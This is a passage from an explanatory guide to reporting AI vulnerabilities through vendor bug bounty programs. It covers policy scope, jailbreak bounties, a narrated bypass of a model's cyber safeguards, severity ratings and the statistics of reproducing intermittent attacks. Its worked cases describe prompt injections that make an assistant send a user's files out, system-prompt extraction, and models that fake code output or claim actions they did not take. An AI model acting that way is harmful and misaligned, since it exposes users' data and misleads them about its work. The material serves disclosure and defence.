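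Of the vendors studied, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel that could be found, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Companies that make large models did better, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a channel. Among vendors of data-science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel, so someone who finds poisoned data on one of these platforms may struggle to find anyone to report it to.

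The researchers divided the AI-related text into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. To check that the labels didn't depend on who applied them, two researchers labelled the same 100 passages separately. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of labels on which they agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.816. If chance alone would have produced 20% agreement, that corresponds to actual agreement of about 85%. This is good, although one author then labelled the remaining passages alone.

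The table gives the number of times policies placed some common types of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Broken authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
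| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages make acceptance look more common than it is. At most ten of the 264 vendors, less than 4%, accept prompt injection in their written policies. A company may also treat an actual report more or less generously than its policy suggests.

Piao and colleagues point out that vendors most reliably accept flaws defined by the security property they violate, such as access to someone else's data. They are more likely to exclude flaws named after a technique, such as jailbreaking, or a bad result, such as a false answer. Reporters should therefore lead with the property. But changing the title won't help if the flaw has no security effect, and many jailbreaks don't give anyone access to anything.

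The policies also gave reasons for excluding flaws:

| Reason | Times given | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrated impact | 8 | Asana excludes issues with "no measurable security impact" |
| Expected model behaviour | 7 | Skyscanner calls some issues acceptable behaviour for a language model |
| Not reproducible | 5 | Meta excludes issues that nobody can consistently reproduce |
| Low risk | 4 | GitHub accepts some risk in exchange for usability |
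| No direct repair | 2 | OpenAI said that it couldn't fix such issues directly |

"Expected model behaviour" is the weakest of these reasons, because it would also have justified dismissing EchoLeak. Lack of impact is a much better reason, because it depends on what the attacker can achieve.

These policies cover only part of what goes wrong with AI in public. Piao and colleagues linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents, and misinformation another 15%, but most policies concentrate on technical security. The comparison is biased because the database depends largely on news stories and public submissions, so a data leak that a company quietly repairs may never appear in it. Even so, a bounty form is often the wrong place for a well-founded complaint about harmful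 answers.

The researchers also used archived policies to find 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was Tripadvisor's exclusion of its AI product in December 2018. Some early dates may be unreliable. The paper lists Asana as accepting prompt injection in 2020 (March in one place, June in another), but Willison didn't name the attack until 2022. About 70% of the mentions date from 2023 and 2024, so the overall pattern of recent growth doesn't depend on the Asana entry. The survey ended before Google opened its AI program and OpenAI opened its safety bounty, so it misses the two largest changes described above.

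### When a policy doesn't mention AI

The largest group in the Edinburgh study, 115 vendors, accepted security reports but had no policy on AI flaws. These vendors may still accept a report of an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, didn't mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy but had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection.

Other companies say how they treat issues they haven't listed. Atlassian treats unlisted AI issues as ineligible, while Hugging Face describes its categories as "not exhaustive" and invites reports of new threats. The same unlisted attack could be out of scope at Atlassian and in scope at Hugging Face, so a reviewer should check for a statement about unlisted issues before arguing about the list.

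A reporting form may also list flaws that the vendor hasn't agreed to accept. HackerOne and Bugcrowd host policies for many vendors, and their forms let reporters choose from a standard list of AI flaws that the platform supplies.

If there is no other guidance, it helps to imagine the same effect without AI. Suppose an ordinary bug in a mail program let a stranger's message send out Maria's files. If the policy would cover that bug, the reporter has a strong argument that it should also cover an injection with the same result. If the policy wouldn't cover a web page that flatters a brand of boots, it probably won't cover an assistant that repeats the flattery either.

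### Six short reports

The table applies the rules to six cases, assuming each company runs the assistant in question. For Google, it uses the current program's rules where the press has described them and the 2023 criteria elsewhere.

| Report | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user makes the assistant insult that same user | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| A shared document makes a colleague's assistant send files out | In | In for consumer Copilot | In if it works reliably | No explicit rule, probably in if a control failed |
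| A user extracts the system prompt | In only if it contains sensitive information | Out | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| A customer's fine-tuned copy stops refusing | Out | Out | Probably out | Probably out |
| A poisoned record changes other customers' answers | Depends on the effect | Depends on the effect | Case by case | No explicit rule |
| A web page makes an assistant favour a product | Probably out unless the effect lasts | Out | Probably out | Probably out |

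An insult is easy to rule out when its only victim is the person who asked for it, and OpenAI gives rude language as an example of what it won't accept. If a stranger's document makes Maria's assistant insult her, she is a victim, and the stranger had no right to instruct her assistant. Microsoft would still call the insult a content issue because it doesn't affect her data or account. The reporter would do better to find out what else the document can make the assistant do.

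The shared document is the clearest security flaw of the six. Its author controls what happens to a colleague's files, which breaches confidentiality under every definition so far. OpenAI requires the attack to work at least half the time. Anyone reporting to Microsoft has to check which Copilot the colleague was using, because the standing consumer program doesn't cover work accounts. Anthropic has no explicit rule, so a report to Anthropic should identify the control that should have stopped the files from leaving.

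A system prompt is usually less valuable than the people who report it think. Microsoft excludes attempts to extract it, and Google's 2023 rule depended on whether it contained anything sensitive. If a shop has put a database password in its bot's instructions, the password is the real finding, and the shop should replace it whether or not the bounty program pays. OpenAI accepts reports that expose its proprietary information but doesn't specify whether a system prompt counts. The case for counting it would be stronger if the prompt contained OpenAI's own confidential instructions than if it belonged to a shop that uses OpenAI's model.

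If only the customer uses the fine-tuned copy, there is no victim, so Google's 2023 rule on backdoors wouldn't cover it. Microsoft's Copilot bounties don't cover fine-tuning services. OpenAI and Anthropic have no specific rule on fine-tuning in these programs, but both exclude jailbreaks, which have a similar effect. A reporter might get further by showing that a bug lets harmful training data skip the provider's screening. OpenAI could then fix that specific bug, though the reporter would still have to show a direct path to user harm.

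The poisoned record is the hardest case, but it becomes much easier to decide once the reviewer knows how the record got there. If one customer could write to another customer's private database, that access is itself a flaw, and every program here would have reason to accept the report even if the assistant's answers never changed. If the record is a public review that anyone may post, the attacker has used an ordinary permission, so the report depends on the review's effect. Google and Microsoft would recognise a security impact if the review made the assistant send refunds to the wrong account. If the assistant only repeated a false returns policy, it would have misled customers, but this may be just a content issue. Google's context manipulation category might cover the lasting change, depending on whether Google regards a shared database as part of each victim's environment.

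If the shoe shop built the bot, the report should go to the shop first, as with the nightly retraining. Microsoft excludes vulnerabilities in applications that its users create, so sending the report to Microsoft would probably just waste time.

The web page that makes an assistant favour a product affects other people, but in the simplest version it changes only one answer, and no program here clearly accepts that. The case for accepting the report is stronger if the page also causes the preference to be stored in the assistant's saved memory for that user, because Google accepts persistent manipulation. It is stronger still if the assistant buys the product without asking. A reviewer who receives only a screenshot of the recommendation should therefore check the saved memory and the log of tool calls before closing the report.

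## Deciding when a jailbreak is a reportable flaw

The four companies' public bounty programs don't normally pay for jailbreaks, but Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for certain jailbreaks, and OpenAI up to $50,000, through programs that researchers must apply to join. These jailbreaks are worth paying for because of the kind of harm that the bypassed safeguard was meant to prevent.

### Google's reasons for leaving jailbreaks out

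In December 2024 Google explained why its bounty excluded jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Duplicates are hard to recognise, which matters to a program that pays only the first person to report a flaw. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be infeasible. Google still said jailbreaks had real negative effects, and it planned grants for selected researchers to study them and find objective ways to judge their impact.

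Programmers can often tell that two reports describe the same bug because one change to the code fixes both. A jailbreak exploits something the model learned, so there is no faulty line of code, and two prompts with no words in common may work for the same reason. In its public security program, Anthropic pays a single bounty when one underlying issue causes several vulnerabilities. A provider could apply the same rule to jailbreaks by strengthening a safeguard against the first one, then treating the second as a duplicate if the safeguard now stops it too. This test could mislabel some reports, because a broad enough safeguard might stop two unrelated jailbreaks. But that is no reason to refuse the reports, since duplicates only make it hard to decide whom to pay.

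Anthropic mostly agrees with Google about the supply of jailbreaks. Its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said that probably no provider could currently make a model perfectly resistant to them. Even so, new jailbreaks can take a lot of work to find. SC Media reported that participants in a public bounty on Claude Fable 5 made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, and only two that worked on a particular task. In Anthropic's own automated tests, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the earlier Opus 4.8, mostly on simple hacking tasks.

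Old jailbreaks also stop working. 0DIN, which runs a bounty program for flaws in AI models, tried its collection of known jailbreaks on three Claude models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because 0DIN lost access to the model before finishing the test. New jailbreaks may not be as rare, since a developer may have trained its safeguards on the old ones.

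The supply argument is much stronger for some models than for others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A company whose model breaks that cheaply could pay for jailbreaks indefinitely without making the model much safer, and would do better to spend the money on safeguards first. If a model has withstood a thousand hours of attacks, its developer learns something new from the next jailbreak that works.

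### When the safeguard is there to stop the user

Google's point about the user's own session fits the obscene poem that Maria coaxed out of her assistant, but it fits badly when the developer built the safeguard to keep dangerous help away from the user. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the user is the attacker, and the victims may be people who have never used the product. A reviewer who looks only for another user's compromised account or a stolen file will wrongly conclude that nobody was affected.

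Whether a developer's restriction is a trust boundary depends on whom it protects. A rule against swearing protects the company's image or the user's comfort, and a user who gets round it for fun does little harm to either. A rule against weapons advice protects other people, so a jailbreak that defeats a rule like this is serious enough to report. It still isn't a vulnerability under the CVE rules, but it is what NIST calls misuse enablement.

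Google is still right that the impact is hard to assess. Any harm happens outside the product, so the provider's logs won't show it. The model's answer may also add nothing to what the user could have found in a library. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only return information easily found with a search engine.

Anthropic used similar reasoning in June 2026 to reject a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic concluded Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the researcher's examples, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The standard is sensible, but the company applying it has an interest in the result. Outsiders also can't easily check the decision, because publishing the examples would spread anything dangerous in them.

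### What "universal" and "detailed" add

A report that a model said something dangerous is hard to grade, because models sometimes give forbidden answers by chance and a persistent reporter can keep trying until one does. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made twenty against Gemini 4 Neon would have a 69% chance of at least one success. A screenshot of that success would be little evidence that the method works in general.

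The private programs deal with this by fixing the questions in advance. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, from 2024, counted a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Reporters could no longer choose the one question their method happened to work on, and Anthropic could compare reports by their results on the same test.

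As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* uses a set of questions about biological threats that Anthropic shares only with accepted participants. The jailbreak must get past Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that block dangerous exchanges according to written principles. It must also be "detailed", meaning it reveals highly specific harmful information. Anthropic scores the detail and accuracy of the answers against an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale, up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. A reporter would therefore earn little or nothing for a jailbreak that stops the model from refusing but produces vague or wrong answers.

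OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered more for one general jailbreak than for several narrower ones. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt, which had to work in a new chat without setting off moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. Both results would have revealed the same information, but a single prompt is easier for an attacker to reuse or pass on. Because each prize was only for the first to succeed, OpenAI also did not have to decide whether a second jailbreak was a duplicate.

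OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions. If a prompt succeeds on each question independently with probability p, it clears all n with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.8, that is about 11% for ten questions and 33% for five, so an unreliable prompt could pass the shorter test more easily. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because a prompt that defeats a safeguard on one biological question is likely to defeat it on similar ones. OpenAI may also have chosen harder questions.

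### How the rewards grew

The largest rewards have more than doubled since 2024. Anthropic (2025) raised its maximum to $25,000 for a short program that tested unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ended on 18 May. It then started a new invite-only program on Claude Opus 4. OpenAI first ran separate campaigns for individual products, such as the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered only ChatGPT agent. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned these campaigns into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000.

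| Program | Maximum reward | What the jailbreak had to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $15,000 | Unreleased safeguards in high-risk fields, including weapons and cybersecurity |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $25,000 | Unreleased safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | $25,000 | Ten biological and chemical questions on GPT-5 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | $25,000 | Five biological questions on GPT-5.5 |
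| Anthropic, terms as of May 2026 | $35,000 | A set of biological questions on its most advanced model |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | $50,000 | A set biological challenge on GPT-5.6 and later models |

Anthropic's main program has narrowed from several high-risk fields to mainly biology, while its rewards have risen. The higher rewards probably reflect stronger safeguards, which take longer to defeat, though Anthropic and OpenAI may also be competing for the same few skilled testers. OpenAI's program should cover the GPT-6 models, since its scope is described as "starting with GPT-5.6 and going forward". OpenAI tells participants about changes in scope, so a reporter should confirm that a GPT-6 model is covered before working on it for weeks.

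Participants in both programs must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's lets them say that the program exists and that they were selected, but they need the company's consent to publish a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Secrecy is easier to justify for jailbreaks, because anyone who reads a working prompt can use it, and it may work on another company's model. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the grading or finding out how many universal jailbreaks the programs have paid for.

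Someone outside these programs can still report to Anthropic through an open form on its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. The form is for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, and Anthropic also accepts reports of such jailbreaks that people find on social media or forums. Contests are another way to get paid. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models.

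### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

Cybersecurity is harder to grade than biological weapons because defenders and attackers often make the same requests, such as finding holes in a piece of code. Anthropic therefore sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories. It always aims to block some requests, such as those to write ransomware. It also blocks high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as developing exploits, until it has better ways to tell who is asking. It allows many low-risk requests, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other models can already find, and it doesn't intend to block routine defence.

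The classifiers also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". Someone can therefore get past a classifier and receive only routine help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

These distinctions became important three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored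 Fable 5 on 1 July.

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't cause the recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people use. In its tests, it found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who helped establish bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, went further, telling The Atlantic that this was just "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence (quoted in Willison, 2026).

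The evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was, but the report was still valid, because a jailbreak can be worth reporting and fixing without being an emergency. The researchers had got past a safeguard meant to stop them, and Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. In return, it accepted more false alarms on ordinary coding work.

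What counts as a bypass can also change from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, says the new model lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, so much of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do would no longer break a rule. A reviewer should check a jailbreak report against the provider's restrictions for that exact model on the date of the test.

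### Is a jailbreak harmless if other models would help anyway?

Under Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, a jailbreak scores zero for "capability gain" if it takes an attacker no further than the tools already available. Anthropic then stops scoring and classes the report as informational. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could have found it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

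This is a good way to decide which reports are urgent, but a poor reason to discard one. Any company could excuse a failed safeguard by pointing to a rival with weaker ones, and FAR.AI's results suggest that such a rival will often exist. The jailbreak may also work on a more dangerous request that nobody has tried yet. A reviewer who receives one harmless-looking answer should check whether the same method works on other requests before closing the case. Only the provider or an authorised tester should try it on dangerous ones.

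Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 along with the draft scale. Its announcement doesn't mention a reward. Other companies are also working on a common standard. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a rating system that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed in November. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a security problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard way to describe severity, so that organisations know what to fix first. By that argument, the endless supply of jailbreaks that Google points to is a reason to grade them instead of excluding them.

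### Jailbreaks that fit no program

A universal jailbreak may affect several companies at once, and a bounty run by one of them can't coordinate the response. In April 2025, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. It considered them low in severity on their own. But by including them in the series it uses for software vulnerabilities, CERT/CC treated a bypassed safeguard as something vendors should be told about and respond to, even though OpenAI's policy would have denied it a CVE entry.

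In a joint post that September, *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute similarly argued that disclosure and bounty programs could help with safeguard bypasses as they have with software flaws. They warned that such programs take a lot of work to run, and advised companies to define the scope clearly and fix the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting outsiders. This advice fits the evidence on the supply of jailbreaks, since a company that opens a bounty too early will mostly pay for ones its own staff could have found.

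In March 2025, Longpre and colleagues made a broader proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted programs to cover flaws in general-purpose AI well beyond conventional security, with legal protection for good-faith researchers and a way to send one report to every company the flaw might affect. A reporter wouldn't first have to prove that a jailbreak was a security vulnerability.

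In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even with this access, he and his co-authors write, companies dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

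The gaps in coverage are widest for dangerous subjects outside biology and cybersecurity. Suppose someone finds a prompt that reliably gets detailed help with chemical weapons from Claude. Neither Anthropic's biological program nor its public security bounty covers this kind of jailbreak, so the reviewer should send the report to the company's separate address for jailbreaks. A jailbreak that only makes Claude swear could go to the same address, but it is less urgent.

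## Testing whether the behaviour can be reproduced

The team that receives a report will try to reproduce the behaviour. A file that crashes an ordinary program will usually do so every time, but an attack on a language model may work for the reporter and fail for the reviewer an hour later, even if neither has made a mistake.

### Why the same input gives different answers

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers call this sampling. Suppose Maria's assistant reads a stranger's email, and the token that would start a message to him then has a 3% probability. The assistant will ignore the email about 97 times in 100.

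Developers can turn this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. The answers can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

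The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

A server handles requests from many customers in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added, which can slightly change the result. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. A reporter can't control how busy the provider's servers are, and so can't control the batch size. When Thinking Machines made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but on a smaller model the change raised the time for a test workload from 26 seconds to 42. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found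 that changes in hardware and batch size could alter one reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%, because small differences early on led to different chains of reasoning.

When a reviewer can't reproduce an attack, they often haven't sent the same input. In 2024 Google listed attacks spread over several turns and differences in system prompts among the things that make AI reports hard to reproduce. If the reporter spent four messages preparing the model and the reviewer copies only the fifth, the attack will probably fail. Google also found that closely related models can respond differently in ways that aren't obvious, and that a flaw can disappear and return as developers retune a model. Anthropic avoids some of this trouble in its private jailbreak program by giving testers access to a copy of the model and classifiers in use at the time.

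### How long to keep trying

According to Google, its triage staff sometimes can't reproduce the behaviour even from a well-written report with a clear video. They then can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the effect happens about once in a hundred attempts and they need to keep trying.

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is

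1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For that chance to reach 95%, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| True success rate | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If a behaviour appears in 1% of tries, a reviewer who tries ten times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, and one who tries a hundred times still has a 37% chance. A result of "could not reproduce" therefore means little unless the reviewer also reports the number of tries.

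The reviewer can also use the reporter's success count, but not a screenshot of a single success, to decide when to stop retrying. Suppose the reporter had 16 successes in 20 tries and the reviewer has had none in five. Even if the true rate were only 58%, five failures in a row would happen about 1% of the time, so the reviewer should look for a difference in the version or settings before trying again.

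These formulas assume that the tries are independent and the rate stays the same. Each try should start in a new conversation, since an earlier refusal left in the conversation can affect the next response. Spreading the tries over more than one day also helps, in case the provider changes something.

### What a count of successes establishes

Eight successes in ten tries suggest a rate of 80%, but a much lower rate could produce the same count. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. If p̂ is the observed share of successes in n tries, its limits are

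[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Intervals calculated this way will contain the true rate in roughly 95% of experiments.

| Successes | Tries | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 8 | 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 16 | 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |

Reproducing the behaviour in eight of ten tries doesn't establish a rate above 50%, but sixteen of twenty does. An observed rate closer to 50% needs far more tries. At 55%, the reporter would need about 385 before the 95% confidence interval excluded 50%.

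The interval is also valid only if the reporter counted every try. Suppose she writes twenty versions of an attack that all work 20% of the time, and tests each version ten times. She has about an even chance that at least one version will succeed five times or more. If she reports only that version, the attack will seem to work at least half the time. She can avoid this by testing the chosen version again and reporting only the new tries.

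More tries won't help if the reporter and the reviewer count different things as success. A reporter might count every reply in which the assistant agrees to send a file, while the reviewer counts only files that arrive. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are "apples-to-oranges". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) likewise distinguishes gaps in the evidence that more data can close from gaps that it can't.

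### OpenAI's 50% rule

To qualify for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, text that hijacks a victim's agent must do so "at least 50% of the time". OpenAI doesn't specify in the announcement how many tries the reporter must make, which matters when an attack's success rate is near 50%. If reviewers made ten tries and required five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail 17% of the time.

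The rule saves triage staff a lot of work. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five tries, so a reviewer can check the report in minutes and show the product team what happens. The rule also discourages people from trying an attack hundreds of times and reporting the one success. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* notes that the top reward of $7,500 is for high-severity issues that are "consistently reproducible".

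But an attacker doesn't need a 50% success rate if he can send the same email to many people. An attack that works 2% of the time and goes to 100 people will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%,

if the attempts are independent. They may not be, since all 100 people could be using the same version of the assistant. In the extreme case, the attack would work on everyone 2% of the time and on nobody the rest of the time. The chance of at least one victim would then be only 2%, but the average number of victims would still be two per 100 emails.

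The 50% rule is a reasonable way to decide which reports to pay for when staff are short of time, but it is a bad test of whether a flaw exists. A company that discards everything below the threshold will miss attacks that are easy to retry. It would do better to keep those reports and run the extra tries itself, because it can automate hundreds of runs on its own systems, while an outsider may not be allowed to. For example, Anthropic tells researchers not to use tools that generate substantial traffic.

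### What the report must record

Anthropic won't pay for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the issue, and if two people report the same flaw, it pays for the first report that it can fully reproduce. For its Microsoft 365 Copilot event in early 2026, Microsoft required the flaw to work on the latest version of the product. It also asked for the conversation's identifier and a description of how the reporter expected the system to behave. A report of manipulation should record:

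- the model and version, with the date and time of each try, because a provider may change a model without changing the name that users see;
- the access route, such as the website, a phone app or a developer's interface, since the ChatGPT memory leak of 2024 worked in the macOS app after OpenAI had blocked it on the web;
- the settings, including temperature if the reporter could choose it, the tools and accounts connected, the permissions granted and whether memory was on;
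- the full conversation from the first turn, with the original files or emails attached;
- the number of tries and successes, and what counted as a success;
- a control run without the manipulation.

A control can establish a cause with surprisingly few tries. Suppose Maria's assistant forwards a file in eight of ten runs with the stranger's email in her inbox, and in none of ten runs without it. If the email made no difference, the eight forwarding runs would be a random eight of the twenty. The chance that all of them would fall in the group with the email is

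C(10, 8) / C(20, 8) = 45 / 125,970,

or about 1 in 2,800, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. So the same eight successes that can't prove a rate above 50% are very strong evidence that the email causes the behaviour.

### When the model only pretends

A behaviour can occur on every attempt and still not be what the reporter thinks it is. Language models have learned from many examples of commands followed by a computer's response, so they can invent a convincing list of a server's files. At temperature zero, the model may write the same list repeatedly.

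A July 2024 version of OpenAI's security bounty rules excludes cases where the model pretends to run code or reveal secrets. It also excludes real code that runs in ChatGPT's sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the model is supposed to run programs. A reporter who believes that code ran outside the sandbox must include the output of a command that identifies the operating system. OpenAI describes what that output looks like inside the sandbox so that reporters can check whether their code ran there.

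That check separates sandboxed code from a real escape, but a model could invent the output of this command too. The reporter can catch this more reliably by asking for something the model can't easily guess. For example, she can make up a long random string, calculate its cryptographic hash on her own computer, then give the assistant the string and ask for its hash. A correct answer is good evidence that a program ran, but the reviewer needs the provider's logs to find out where it ran or anything else about it.

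The reporter should also verify any action the assistant claims to have taken. If an assistant writes "I have forwarded the file", the reporter should check that the file reached the receiving test account before counting the attempt as a success.

### How AI-written reports raised the burden of proof

In 2026 triage teams had much less time for such checks, because AI had made reports very easy to write. In *Needle problem?*, Bugcrowd founder Ellis (2026) estimates that good reports and noise both increased about tenfold. He says triage queues were built never to miss anything, and that this approach is now failing. If he is right, the system can fail even if the share of good reports stays the same. A team that used to receive 10 good reports and 90 bad ones would now have 1,000 to read.

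Other accounts suggest that the share did fall, at least in some places. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false positives or low-quality AI output. The data-transfer tool curl had suspended its bounty in January, and the software company Nextcloud paused its own in April. Apple limited the number of open reports in August (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*).

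In March, according to Keverenge, Google's open-source program was receiving AI-written reports that invented ways to trigger a bug, while others found real mistakes in code that could never run. Google tightened its rules to ask for stronger proof, but still froze reports of product vulnerabilities in October. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google as saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. The freeze doesn't cover supply-chain reports or anything submitted earlier, and Google plans an update in the first quarter of 2027. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) adds that flaws in open-source projects closely linked to Google's AI products go to its separate AI program.

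GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept its program open and made it harder to submit weak reports. It now requires a working demonstration of a flaw's impact, and considers a report incomplete if it only says the flaw "could lead to" harm. It welcomes the use of AI as long as the researcher has reproduced the result. In July GitHub (2026) added an invite-only tier with faster responses for researchers who have already submitted good findings. Those without a sufficient record on HackerOne can make up to four initial submissions to the public program while they build one.

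GitHub also expects the demonstration to show an attacker getting past a security control. It generally won't accept a prompt injection in content that a user chose to give an AI tool, because the user decided to trust that content. This is fair if someone downloads a stranger's project and asks an assistant to run it. It is much less fair in a case like EchoLeak, where the software selected the attacker's email and the employee had only asked a question. A reporter should therefore record what the victim did as well as what the model did.

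Demanding a working demonstration is a sensible response to invented bugs. Anthropic also demands one, and may close theoretical reports written by AI. But the requirement suits flaws that work every time. A reviewer with hundreds of reports waiting may try an attack only three times, which leaves a 94% chance of missing one that succeeds 2% of the time. A reporter with an intermittent flaw needs to make the reviewer's work as quick as possible by putting the success count and the control at the top and attaching the full transcripts.

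## Rating severity and setting the reward

A team that has reproduced an attack must decide how urgently to fix the flaw and, if it runs a bounty, how much to pay. Equally severe flaws can earn different rewards. Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for a prompt injection and up to $30,000 for a conventional code injection, even when it gives them the same severity rating.

### Microsoft's severity levels

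Microsoft publishes a severity table that its security staff use as a guideline. Prompt injection has three rows:

| What the attacker can do | What the victim must do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions for that user | Nothing | Critical |
| The same | Click once or more, or interact in some other way | Important |
| Only influence the output | Makes no difference | None (a content issue) |

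Adversarial perturbations have the same three levels. An altered picture that is only mislabeled has no severity rating, but it would be Critical if the wrong label gave the attacker someone's data without that person clicking anything.

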